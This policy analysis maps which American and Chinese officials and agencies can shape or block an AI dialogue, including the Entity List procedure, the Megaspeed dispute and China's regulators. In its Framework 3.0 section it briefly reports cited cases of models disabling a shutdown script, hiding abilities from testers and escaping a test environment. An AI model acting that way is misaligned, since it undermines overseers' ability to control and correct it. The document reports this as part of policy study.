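Bessent leads the AI dialogue because it grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already assigned to him. Asia Society adds that he has a long-standing interest in AI, but that his small staff will struggle to coordinate the many agencies that want to take part. His department's own interest is in how AI affects financial stability, cyber security and wider economic policy. He supports talking to Beijing, though as the stronger party. He told CNBC in May that the two countries were the "AI superpowers" and that the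 United States was still the "undisputed leader", Semafor reported.

Leading the talks gives Bessent control over the timing and much of the agenda. He can also raise AI and tariffs in the same conversation with Vice-Premier He Lifeng. But he would need the cooperation of Lutnick, who runs the Commerce Department, for two different kinds of deal. If He Lifeng asked for easier access to chips, Commerce would have to change a rule or grant licences. If the two sides wanted to compare ways of testing models, as Bessent proposed before the Shenzhen summit, he would need testers who work for Commerce.

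This weakness could help Bessent in bargaining. Putnam's two-level model predicts that a negotiator is harder to push when he can truthfully say that another department would refuse a concession. The weakness also makes his promises less credible to the Chinese side, which cannot easily tell whether an obstacle he cites is real.

Asia Society calls the wider problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which the American agencies that know most about advanced models have little power over them, while the agencies with power often lack people who can evaluate a model. Treasury has access to the president but has no model testers and no authority over export controls.

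### Commerce: chips and model tests in one department

Two parts of the Commerce Department matter for the talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has broad power over chip exports. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in the week of the Shenzhen summit, restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Commerce Secretary Lutnick can add countries to those five after consulting either the secretary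 of state or the national security adviser. Rubio holds both posts, so Lutnick would have to consult him but would not need his consent.

Other departments have more say over individual licences. When departments disagree about an application, it goes to an Operating Committee made up of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. Its chair is a Commerce civil servant who is supposed to decide neutrally, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. A political appointee from Commerce chairs the next committee up. The U.S. Code allows the Operating Committee to decide by majority vote on a few subjects, including "emerging or foundational technology". The other departments' influence in a dispute over AI chips may therefore depend on how officials classify the chips.

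Commerce has an interest in both American exports and security, and Lutnick reportedly believes that strict enforcement could damage relations with China. In *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, Rogelberg (2026) summarises New York Times reporting that Lutnick argued to senior White House officials that export restrictions would worsen the trade war. She also cites a Reuters report that he decided not to add about 100 companies, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, to the Entity List.

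In another case she describes, Trump officials approached Oracle about cancelling a $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese technology group Tencent. Jeff Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, told colleagues that Lutnick had concerns because cancelling would halt the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

CAISI has much less legal power than BIS. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their models, and it cannot stop a release. Asia Society says it has more expertise in testing these models than any other part of the government, and considers it indispensable to serious talks about them. But its position is insecure. The White House forced out its head in April, and administration officials reportedly told it in June to pause publishing its evaluation reports. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official, took over and still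 led the centre in July. Asia Society also says that American officials, including CAISI's, had not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

CAISI could not formally veto an exchange on testing, but without its staff Bessent would have to find technical delegates elsewhere, perhaps at the Energy Department, whose nuclear security agency has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024.

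### State, the Trade Representative and the White House offices

Rubio runs the State Department and, as national security adviser, coordinates policy across departments. Officials from the State Department and the National Security Council led the American delegation in Geneva, but accounts of the 2026 talks don't describe either in a comparable role. The best public evidence of Rubio's priorities concerns enforcement. He oversaw a memo on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending American chips to China. He could still shape a deal because the Case-Zablocki Act requires American officials to consult the secretary of state before concluding an international agreement.

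The State Department would probably gain influence if the talks turned to military risk, because it has a bureau for arms control and strategic stability. Asia Society calls the bureau the natural place for that part of the dialogue, but doubts that arms-control methods would suit talks about testing and releasing commercial models, where companies have so much at stake. It also names Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state who works on securing the supply chain for American AI data centres, as a possible delegate. When it assessed him, he had not focused much on governing advanced models.

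Greer, the Trade Representative, joined Bessent for the New York talks. His office negotiates trade agreements and can impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. If China asked for lower tariffs in return for cooperation on AI, Greer could resist, though Trump could overrule him. He has no vote on the Entity List.

Kratsios can advise on a deal but has no legal power to veto one. He helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, which promotes American AI, and he has warned against a drift towards "global governance", which makes him an obstacle to China's preference for the United Nations. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has tried to make his office the lead agency on advanced models. David Sacks, who coordinated AI policy from the White House, stepped down in March, and Asia Society was still discussing a possible successor in the summer. That left no obvious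 official below the president to settle a dispute between Treasury and Commerce over AI.

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

An interagency body called the End-User Review Committee decides which foreign organisations go on the Entity List. The procedure, as the Bureau of Industry and Security sets it out, works as follows:

1. A member agency sends a proposal to the committee's chair, who comes from Commerce.
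2. The chair circulates the proposal to the other members.
3. The committee votes within 30 days of that circulation, unless the members unanimously agree to wait.
4. A majority can add a company. Removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote.
5. An agency that objects to the result can appeal to two higher bodies and then to the president.
6. BIS drafts the change to the list.

Commerce, Defense, Energy and State are the voting members of the End-User Review Committee. Treasury "is not a voting member" but gives advice when needed, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-User Review Committee (ERC)*. The regulation is less clear, since it includes Treasury among the members "where appropriate".

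Commerce has only one vote, so it cannot formally veto an addition. Its main advantage is that, as chair, it controls when the 30-day period begins. The period starts when the chair circulates a proposal, and the regulation sets no deadline for circulating it. Agencies can appeal a vote, but if the chair holds a proposal back, there is no vote to appeal. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) would have started the period on the date of submission, but in August 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* still started it at circulation.

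The procedure also makes restrictions easier to impose than to lift. If China asked to have one of its companies removed from the list, any of the four departments could refuse, and the others would have to appeal to more senior officials.

### The Megaspeed dispute

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspected it of diverting some of the chips to China in breach of export controls. They also suspect a former executive of working for Chinese intelligence, but the allegation is unproven and China denies it.

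Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected a site with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. This chronology comes from the two departments' joint statement of 17 November 2026, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

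Anonymous officials describe a less orderly process. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, an Axios article of 11 November, that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick and his advisers to act since the autumn of 2025. In May, before Trump's visit to Beijing, Lutnick received the memo that Rubio had overseen. Officials also warned Kessler repeatedly in meetings of deputies, and he replied that it was "a decision for the secretary". His reply is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which gives the decision to the committee.

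According to the same sources, Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November why Megaspeed was not on the list, and Lutnick said he would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson denied the whole account, saying the two secretaries "had no such conversation". *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy Over Reluctance to Flag Nvidia Chip* (2026) reports that CNN had also heard about the confrontation, from two people familiar with it. That makes the story more credible, although some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets.

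Bessent neither confirmed nor denied the exchange on CNBC on 13 November, saying that he did not repeat conversations from the Situation Room. He did confirm the underlying disagreement, saying that Treasury, Defense, State and the Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that "Commerce has the pen". Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, quotes him as telling viewers to ask Commerce about its "internal processes".

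Bessent's list of four supporters may not have been a majority, because only State and Defense certainly had a vote. With four voting departments, an addition needs three votes. State and Defense could have outvoted Commerce with Energy's support, but Bessent did not mention Energy. Under the rules, a two-two split would have sent the case to the next level. No public account shows whether any agency submitted a formal proposal before November or, if one did, when the chair circulated it. "The pen" could therefore mean that Commerce held up a proposal, or that the other departments never forced a vote.

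Reporters have offered two main explanations for the delay. Curi and Caputo's sources said that Lutnick feared escalating the trade war. The New York Times, in a report they cite, wrote that Kessler had abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. Both could be true, but fear of escalation explains more of what Commerce did. The department had added no company to the Entity List for more than a year. In November 2025 it had also suspended a rule that extended controls to affiliates of listed companies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues that suspension until 10 January 2027. Nvidia's influence over one customer's case would not explain such a broad pause. The criminal investigation may have been another reason to wait, though the published accounts do not give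 it as one.

On 23 November the government announced that it was adding Megaspeed to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They now need a licence for any item under American export rules, and officials will presume that applications should be denied. Bot Mutiny points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but contains no finding that diversion took place. Bot Mutiny also found no report of criminal charges.

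One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a Reuters report cited by Bot Mutiny. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

The listing came 18 days after the reported confrontation and four days after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Commerce had delayed action for about a year, according to the officials, but it acted within two weeks of the dispute becoming public.

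The Megaspeed case also shows that an official's job is an unreliable guide to his position. The official in charge of talks with Beijing wanted enforcement and the official in charge of export controls wanted restraint, the reverse of what their jobs might suggest.

### Congress

Lutnick's handling of the case has brought in the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Semafor's sources said the White House first told him not to appear, according to Political Wire's *Lutnick Reverses and Will Testify Before Congress* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced on 3 December that he would testify voluntarily and in public on 17 December. The committee subpoenaed him anyway, according to Carter's *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* (2026).

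Caputo and Kight (2026) reported on 4 December, in *GOP "hunger" to remove Lutnick rises in the Senate*, that some Republican senators want to help Democrats remove Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department would keep its powers if he left, but a successor who had watched the hearings might be warier of easing export controls as part of a deal with China.

Senators' views on talking to Beijing do not follow party lines. Semafor asked three of them in May. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration's approach and wanted "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted to see the details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and thought a channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Three senators are too few to represent the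 whole Senate, but sceptics can be expected to object that China would use technical exchanges to learn about American models.

Congress has the most influence over chips. It passed the current export-control law in 2018 as part of the annual defence bill, to which lawmakers often attach other measures because they rarely let it fail. In early December 2026, they were considering stricter chip controls for this year's bill and seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). If Congress wrote a chip limit into law, Bessent could no longer offer to relax it, and Commerce could not relax it by regulation.

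Three proposals on advanced AI would affect the talks less directly. All of them would create a regulator inside Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in what they would add to those powers:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would add no binding federal safety standards.
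- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

By placing the regulator in Commerce, the bills would further separate the department that leads the talks from the one that has authority over AI. They would also give American negotiators a clear legal power, which they now lack, to back a promise to keep a dangerous model off the market. None had become law by 4 December. This Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

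### What a president can agree alone

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Presidents avoid that vote by making executive agreements under their existing powers, or political commitments that are not legally binding. Everything the two governments have announced on AI so far fits within the president's existing powers.

| Commitment | Who must approve it on the American side | Who can undo it |
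|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, incident channel or joint statement | The president | The president |
| Easing a chip rule that Commerce made | Commerce or the president | Commerce, the president, or Congress by law |
| Taking a company off the Entity List | All four voting departments, or a higher body on appeal | A majority of the committee |
| A general duty on American companies to test or withhold models | Usually Congress | Congress |
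| A treaty | The president and two-thirds of senators present | Disputed; presidents have withdrawn from treaties alone |

The suspended affiliates rule shows how quickly the executive branch can act. BIS paused it for a year, then extended the pause by two months, without first asking for public comment. It could bring the rule back just as quickly. A Chinese negotiator who received such a concession would know that another trade dispute or a new president could end it.

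It is less clear when a deal on AI models would need Congress. The administration used existing export-control rules to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, and it might use them again to carry out a promise to China to keep dangerous models from third parties. A promise to limit what American companies develop for use at home would be much harder to fit under a law about exports.

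## Which Chinese officials can shape or block a deal?

Xi Jinping can approve or stop any agreement on AI. Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side of the economic talks, which now include AI. Ministries and regulators test models, police AI companies and draft technical standards. Communist Party bodies above them set the limits on what they can offer.

China has published no procedure for agreeing to an AI deal, so outsiders rely on organisation charts, official texts and what their Chinese contacts tell them. The United States, by contrast, publishes its rules on who votes on the Entity List.

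### Party commissions and the ministries below them

Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, China's cabinet, and the ministries under it. The Party runs a parallel set of bodies, and together the two systems make up the party-state. The Party bodies that matter most for AI are the central commissions, where senior leaders set policy for a whole field such as cyberspace, science, finance or foreign affairs. According to Sheehan, the Party controls the state by having agencies report upwards to Party bodies and through Party committees inside the ministries.

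Each commission has an office that handles its daily work, and some government agencies also serve as that office. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The science ministry houses the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission. The science minister, Yin Hejun, directs that office, so he can advise the leadership through the Party as well as through the government.

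Formal rank is a poor guide to who handles AI. He Lifeng leads the AI talks, although Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, outranks him. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest leadership body, while He Lifeng belongs only to the wider Politburo. Ding also chairs the science commission and oversees the planning commission and the Finance Ministry. But He Lifeng runs the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs, and he already knew Bessent from the trade negotiations.

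Li Qiang outranks both vice-premiers in the government and is vice-chair of that economic commission, but public accounts of the AI talks don't describe him taking a direct part. Cai Qi's power comes from the Party, where he is Xi's chief of staff and has succeeded Xi as chair of the cyberspace commission. Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, is far junior to all of them, but he reportedly worked with Bessent on setting up the dialogue before the May summit.

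Different leaders therefore oversee different parts of any deal. He Lifeng negotiates, Cai Qi oversees the regulator, and Ding oversees science and, nominally, planning. The premier could settle a dispute between two ministries, but a dispute between He Lifeng's trade team and Cai Qi's regulator would involve both the government and the Party, and would probably have to go to Xi.

| Body | Main task in AI | Senior leader linked to it | What it could hold up |
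|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Binding rules; registration and testing of models | Cai Qi | Exchanges on model tests; incident reports from Chinese companies |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning; computing capacity; coordination of AI policy | Ding Xuexiang formally, He Lifeng through his career | Commitments that would slow the spread of AI |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Scientific advice and research funding | Ding Xuexiang | Joint scientific assessments |
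| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses and standards | Zhang Guoqing | Shared industry standards |
| Foreign Ministry | Diplomacy on AI | Leaders of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | The wording of a joint text |
| Commerce Ministry | Export controls and trade talks | He Lifeng, in talks with Washington | Trade concessions tied to AI |
| Finance Ministry | Contact with the US Treasury | Ding Xuexiang | Little on AI itself |

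The last column is an inference from each body's tasks, because no published rule gives any of them a veto over an AI agreement.

### The Cyberspace Administration

Sheehan finds that throughout this system, the officials best placed to deal with Americans often lack real power, while those with power often lack the experience or inclination to deal with foreigners. The Cyberspace Administration is a good example.

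The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has more direct power over Chinese AI models than any other agency. It wrote and enforces the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. It also set up the system under which developers must register their models and test them before release. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. A promise to the United States about how Chinese companies test their models would have little effect if the CAC declined to enforce it.

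The agency has much less experience of talking to foreign governments. In the early 2010s it often dealt with American technology companies, which still hoped to enter the Chinese market, and it hosts an annual internet conference in Wuzhen. As far as Sheehan knows, though, it has not spent much time discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. He describes it as focused on the Party, ideology and domestic affairs.

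The regulator's original interest in AI was political. It wanted to stop chatbots and recommendation systems from weakening China's controls on online content, a goal it calls "content security". Much of its testing system grew out of that aim, and some of the tests check for politically forbidden answers. If Bessent's team proposed comparing tests, the Americans would have no use for those, and the Chinese might not want to discuss them.

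In the past two years or so, the agency and the organisations under it have also begun to address psychological harm, cyberattacks that use AI, and the practical risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). This gives the two governments more to compare.

Sheehan would put the regulator in charge of a working group on testing and standards, but he doubts that it would lead a delegation. This seems sensible, because the regulator's officials could gain experience of foreign talks by taking part in them, while diplomats would still have no more power over Chinese AI companies. But a working group can only do what its superiors allow, and Cai Qi, who oversees the regulator, has no known role in the talks.

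### Framework 2.0 and its successor

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of guidelines published in 2025, is the clearest evidence that the regulator's concerns have widened. It covers a wide range of AI risks, with considerable attention to extreme ones, such as humans losing control of an AI system. Two organisations under the Cyberspace Administration published it, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and CNCERT, which coordinates responses to cyber incidents.

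The framework is guidance, so a company does not break the law just by ignoring it. But TC260 uses the framework's list of risks to decide which technical standards to write, and many of these standards now come from a new working group on AI safety and security. They spell out how companies should test models and manage risks, and the Cyberspace Administration can rely on them when it enforces its rules. Companies may therefore later have a legal duty to address a risk on the list, or the risk may never lead to a standard.

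TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, six days before the New York talks. The Cyberspace Administration guided the work, and research institutes, companies and the administration's data and technology centre helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released").

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shares many of the concerns of Western safety researchers. It says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, because models can improve themselves, and that people should watch whether AI development outruns human foresight and control. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also calls for work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks.

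The same text also describes promoting AI innovation as the foremost task. Its list of risks to AI supply chains includes "unilateral coercive measures" by certain countries, such as export controls. A Chinese official at a meeting on AI safety could therefore cite the government's own list of safety risks to justify bringing up American chip restrictions. An American who wanted to keep chips and safety separate would have to argue about what counts as a safety risk.

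### The planning commission

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) has the widest reach of the seven bodies. It plans the economy and controls a lot of funding. Before 2023, its work on AI was mainly building computing capacity. After ChatGPT's release showed how far behind China was, the leadership reconsidered how to balance control of technology companies against their growth, and asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries.

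The commission also leads "AI+", the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy. Its interests are adoption and computing power, so it would probably resist any commitment that slowed the growth of either. It would object much less to rules against criminals misusing models.

In 2023 the government created a National Data Administration under the planning commission to put data to economic use. It gave the new body some of the authority over data held by the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which had concentrated on controlling data. The new body's first head came from the regulator, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise. The commission and the regulator might well disagree about an AI agreement too, since the commission would worry about growth and the regulator about control.

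As a counterpart, the commission offers broad policy knowledge and ties to several top leaders, but its coordinating role has not been announced. If one of its officials promised that other ministries would cooperate, the American side would have no public document to check whether he could secure that cooperation.

### CnAISDA, China's answer to foreign safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is not really equivalent to CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, though an American official looking for CAISI's Chinese counterpart would soon come across it.

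According to Sheehan, the association began because China did not want to be left out of an international network of AI safety institutes. The Biden administration was preparing the network's first meeting for November 2024, and foreign contacts told China that it would need an institute of its own even to be considered. Chinese specialists who cared about safety pressed the government to create one, and parts of the bureaucracy then competed to control it.

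The government chose an association of existing organisations instead of a single institute and launched it at the Paris AI summit in early 2025. Its members include Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan are among the prominent figures connected with it. The association is formally outside the government, though Sheehan and others heard that it comes under the planning commission.

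The association's members have considerable influence over testing and policy, but it is unclear whether the association adds to the power they already had. It can bring Chinese specialists together to meet foreign ones, which is largely why it was created, but nothing published shows that it can order a test, delay a model's release or make commitments on a ministry's behalf. CAISI cannot stop a release, but unlike the association, it is part of a government department.

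The arrangement also separates expertise from rule-making. The association reportedly answers to the planning commission, while the main safety standards come from committees under the Cyberspace Administration. An exchange on testing methods could start with the association's members, but it would eventually have to involve the Cyberspace Administration to change what Chinese companies must do.

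### The science and industry ministries

The science ministry was once central to AI policy. It led the national AI plan of 2017, and its expert committees wrote ethical principles whose language reappeared in later documents, including China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Since the 2023 reorganisation it has concentrated on scientific strategy and advising the leadership. People in China have described it to Sheehan as "the OSTP of China", after the White House science office that Michael Kratsios runs. The Chinese ministry, however, has a larger role in handing out research money.

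The science ministry would suit a conversation about where AI is heading and what a much more capable system might do. It can take a warning from American scientists to the top of the Party through the commission that Ding chairs. It is less useful for settling rules, where its influence has shrunk. It had promoted compulsory ethics reviews for sensitive research, including AI, but the industry ministry took the lead when the government turned them into a final regulation in 2025.

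The industry ministry is responsible for AI in factories and other practical settings. It co-signs the regulator's AI rules, and its research and standards bodies do much of the technical work behind them, including writing standards and testing and certifying products. Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier who went to Paris in 2025, oversees the ministry. It mainly wants Chinese companies to be able to build and sell AI products. Its engineers could compare Chinese and American standards in detail, but extreme risks fall largely outside their work.

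### The ministries that know the Americans

Unlike officials at the Cyberspace Administration, those at the Foreign, Commerce and Finance ministries deal with foreigners regularly and have little direct power over AI models.

The Foreign Ministry has made its Department of Arms Control responsible for coordinating AI policy within the ministry, and the department's head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Sheehan would consider a delegation led by this department better than the one in Geneva, which the ministry's North American department led. The arms control diplomats know the international debates on AI and would word any text carefully, but they would need another agency to carry out a promise on model testing.

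Sheehan would also welcome more Party officials at the talks. China has usually left diplomacy to state bodies, but the Party's foreign affairs commission was on the delegation list in Geneva. If officials from its cyberspace or science commissions also came, the Americans would be closer to the people who make decisions.

The Commerce Ministry handles export controls and takes part in the talks through the trade negotiations. It has reason to keep AI in those negotiations. After the New York talks, its spokesman He Yadong said that China would stay in close contact on follow-up work under the trade mechanism, Global Times reported. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun said four days later, after the Washington summit, that China was ready to continue exchanges through "the artificial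 intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", which is not the name the Americans use.

Each ministry may have been claiming the talks for itself. A simpler explanation is that each spokesman described the channel his ministry works with, and that the summit, which fell between their statements, had changed the arrangements. Neither ministry has said which of them would prepare a session devoted only to AI.

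Liao Min's early contacts with Bessent gave the Finance Ministry a claim to coordinate the talks, and the ministry is the obvious counterpart to the US Treasury. But it has little direct involvement in AI policy. If it kept the coordinating role, it would depend on other agencies for testers, as the Treasury does.

### What Beijing says it wants

In public, Chinese officials ask for human control of AI, equal treatment and an end to what they see as American efforts to hold China back.

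The goal of keeping AI under human control comes from Xi himself. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to remain safe and controllable. TC260 repeated his phrase as a guiding principle of Framework 3.0 in September. When official bodies adopt a leader's phrase in this way, officials have little freedom to drop the goal, but they have much more freedom to decide what it requires, because Xi's phrase does not specify any test, limit or inspection.

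The strongest recent statement of the risk appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing writes that AI could develop goals people did not intend during an "intelligence explosion" and might even threaten human survival, and that no country could manage such risks alone.

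An essay in *Qiushi* is good evidence of what the Party is willing to have its members read and repeat, but it is not an instruction to negotiators. Qing does not mention the dialogue with the United States, and spends much of the essay attacking "certain countries" for stretching the idea of national security, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming clubs that bypass the United Nations. Qing says this has damaged trust between the major powers and held back cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

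Qing's advice is also milder than the warning. Qing suggests that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate alerts, public health, disaster relief and services for ordinary people, and build trust from there. None of these would do much about a model that had escaped human control. Qing may believe that trust has to come first, or may be writing mainly for developing countries, which the essay discusses at length. On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website published an extract that included the warning about human survival but not the passage on export controls. The omission may mean little, since the extract is the first part of the essay and links to the rest.

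Chinese diplomats regularly stress equal standing with Washington. Xie Feng, the ambassador to the United States, spoke in November of a stable relationship built on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"事宜* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' in talks with China during APEC"). On AI, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views aisafetychina summarised in May, supports exchanges on incident reports and ways of testing models, provided both sides share. But she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Bessent's offer to exchange best practices could meet her condition, but his talk in May of spreading American practices and "U.S. values" around the world conflicts with it.

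The third demand covers both chip controls and alliances. On the day the *Qiushi* essay appeared, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning whether an AI declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries would affect the coming summit. She replied that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) ("Foreign Ministry: all sides should work together on AI development and governance"). About the summit, she said only that the two sides were in contact. She criticised the declaration without threatening the summit, which Beijing evidently did not want to put at risk.

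### What analysts think it wants

Relief from chip controls is the best-documented interest that outsiders attribute to Beijing, since Chinese officials have raised the controls since Geneva. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three research assistants call chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. They think China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval", meaning sales with American revenue-sharing and testing requirements, as a substitute for fair market access. Beijing has also limited purchases of Nvidia chips. Its interest may therefore be a supply that Washington cannot cut off, which a few export licences would not provide.

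A wish for stable relations fits the evidence almost as well. Geopolitechs drew that conclusion from the choice of department in Geneva, and in September Guo Jiakun described the AI talks as part of a relationship of "strategic stability". If stability is Beijing's main aim, regular meetings would count as a success even if they produced little on AI. The Fudan researchers come close to this view when they write that communication has value in itself while conditions for wider cooperation are missing.

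It is harder to show that China wants to use the talks to gain time. The suspicion is reasonable because long negotiations with few results would give Chinese chipmakers time to grow, and the Fudan researchers say these companies are already expanding production. Qing's advice to begin with easy subjects could serve the same purpose. But people involved in China's negotiations described a more demanding agenda in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss at November's AI dialogue?"), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. They said that there had been very little time in September and that the two governments planned to move on to specific questions in November.

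The commentary lists three possible subjects for talks: a shared way of grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and the inclusion of AI in wider US-China exchanges, with full participation for China and a voice for other countries. On incidents, it calls for agreement on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government fails to report. A government that only wanted delay would have little reason to ask for deadlines and penalties. However, a commentary in state-linked media does not commit Beijing to anything, and no public account shows that Chinese officials put these proposals to the Americans in Shenzhen.

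Other Chinese scholars also favour narrow, practical work. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and prefers technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises based on AI accidents and agreement on basic terms. She also warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would add cross-border risks, such as runaway agents and terrorist misuse, to the agenda. These scholars do not speak for the government, though aisafetychina thinks they help shape the debate in China. They are easier for Americans to meet than the officials who would have to carry out their ideas, because they can raise those ideas without committing a ministry.

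Analysts infer Chinese officials' interest in controlling information mainly from the structure of the system. The Cyberspace Administration began by policing content and answers to the Party leader's chief of staff, so it is likely to be careful about what it tells a foreign government. The incident channel would test this. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into computers abroad, the company would have to tell the Cyberspace Administration or CNCERT, someone would have to decide how serious the event was, and another official would have to clear the details for Washington. The Ministry of State Security, which takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities, might want some of those details withheld. He Lifeng could agree to the channel in a single meeting with Bessent, but it would work only if the regulator passed on bad news quickly.

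## Who gains and who loses from sales of AI chips to China?

Nvidia's H200 is a processor for training and running large AI models. Its generation, Hopper, is two behind Nvidia's newest chips. The United States barred exports of the H200 to China until late 2025, when Trump agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy it. Beijing then let in only some of the chips, and Nvidia stopped sending them in November 2026.

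Nvidia and the big Chinese internet companies both wanted more chip sales, but the US and Chinese governments limited them. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, gains whenever either government blocks a sale. The table shows what each participant would gain or lose if sales grew. Most entries are inferences from the participant's business or official task.

| Participant | Would gain | Would lose | Power over a sale |
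|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue; developers who stay with its software | Political goodwill in Washington | Can refuse to ship |
| US licensing officials | Some influence over what China buys | Certainty about where chips end up | Grant or refuse licences |
| American AI labs | Little | Part of their lead; perhaps some chip supply | Lobbying |
| Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | Chips that Chinese makers cannot yet match | Security, if they come to rely on a supply that Washington can stop | Can order, but need both governments' permission |
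| Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers | Little | Customers, revenue and software developers | Lobbying |
| Beijing's planners | Faster progress in Chinese AI | A protected market for Chinese chips | Allow or block imports |

### How many chips reached China

The Commerce Department began reviewing H200 applications one by one in January 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia must bring them into the United States for inspection before sending them to the customer. They incur a 25 per cent tariff on entry. This tariff gives the government a share of each sale, which it could not collect by taxing the export because the Constitution forbids export taxes.

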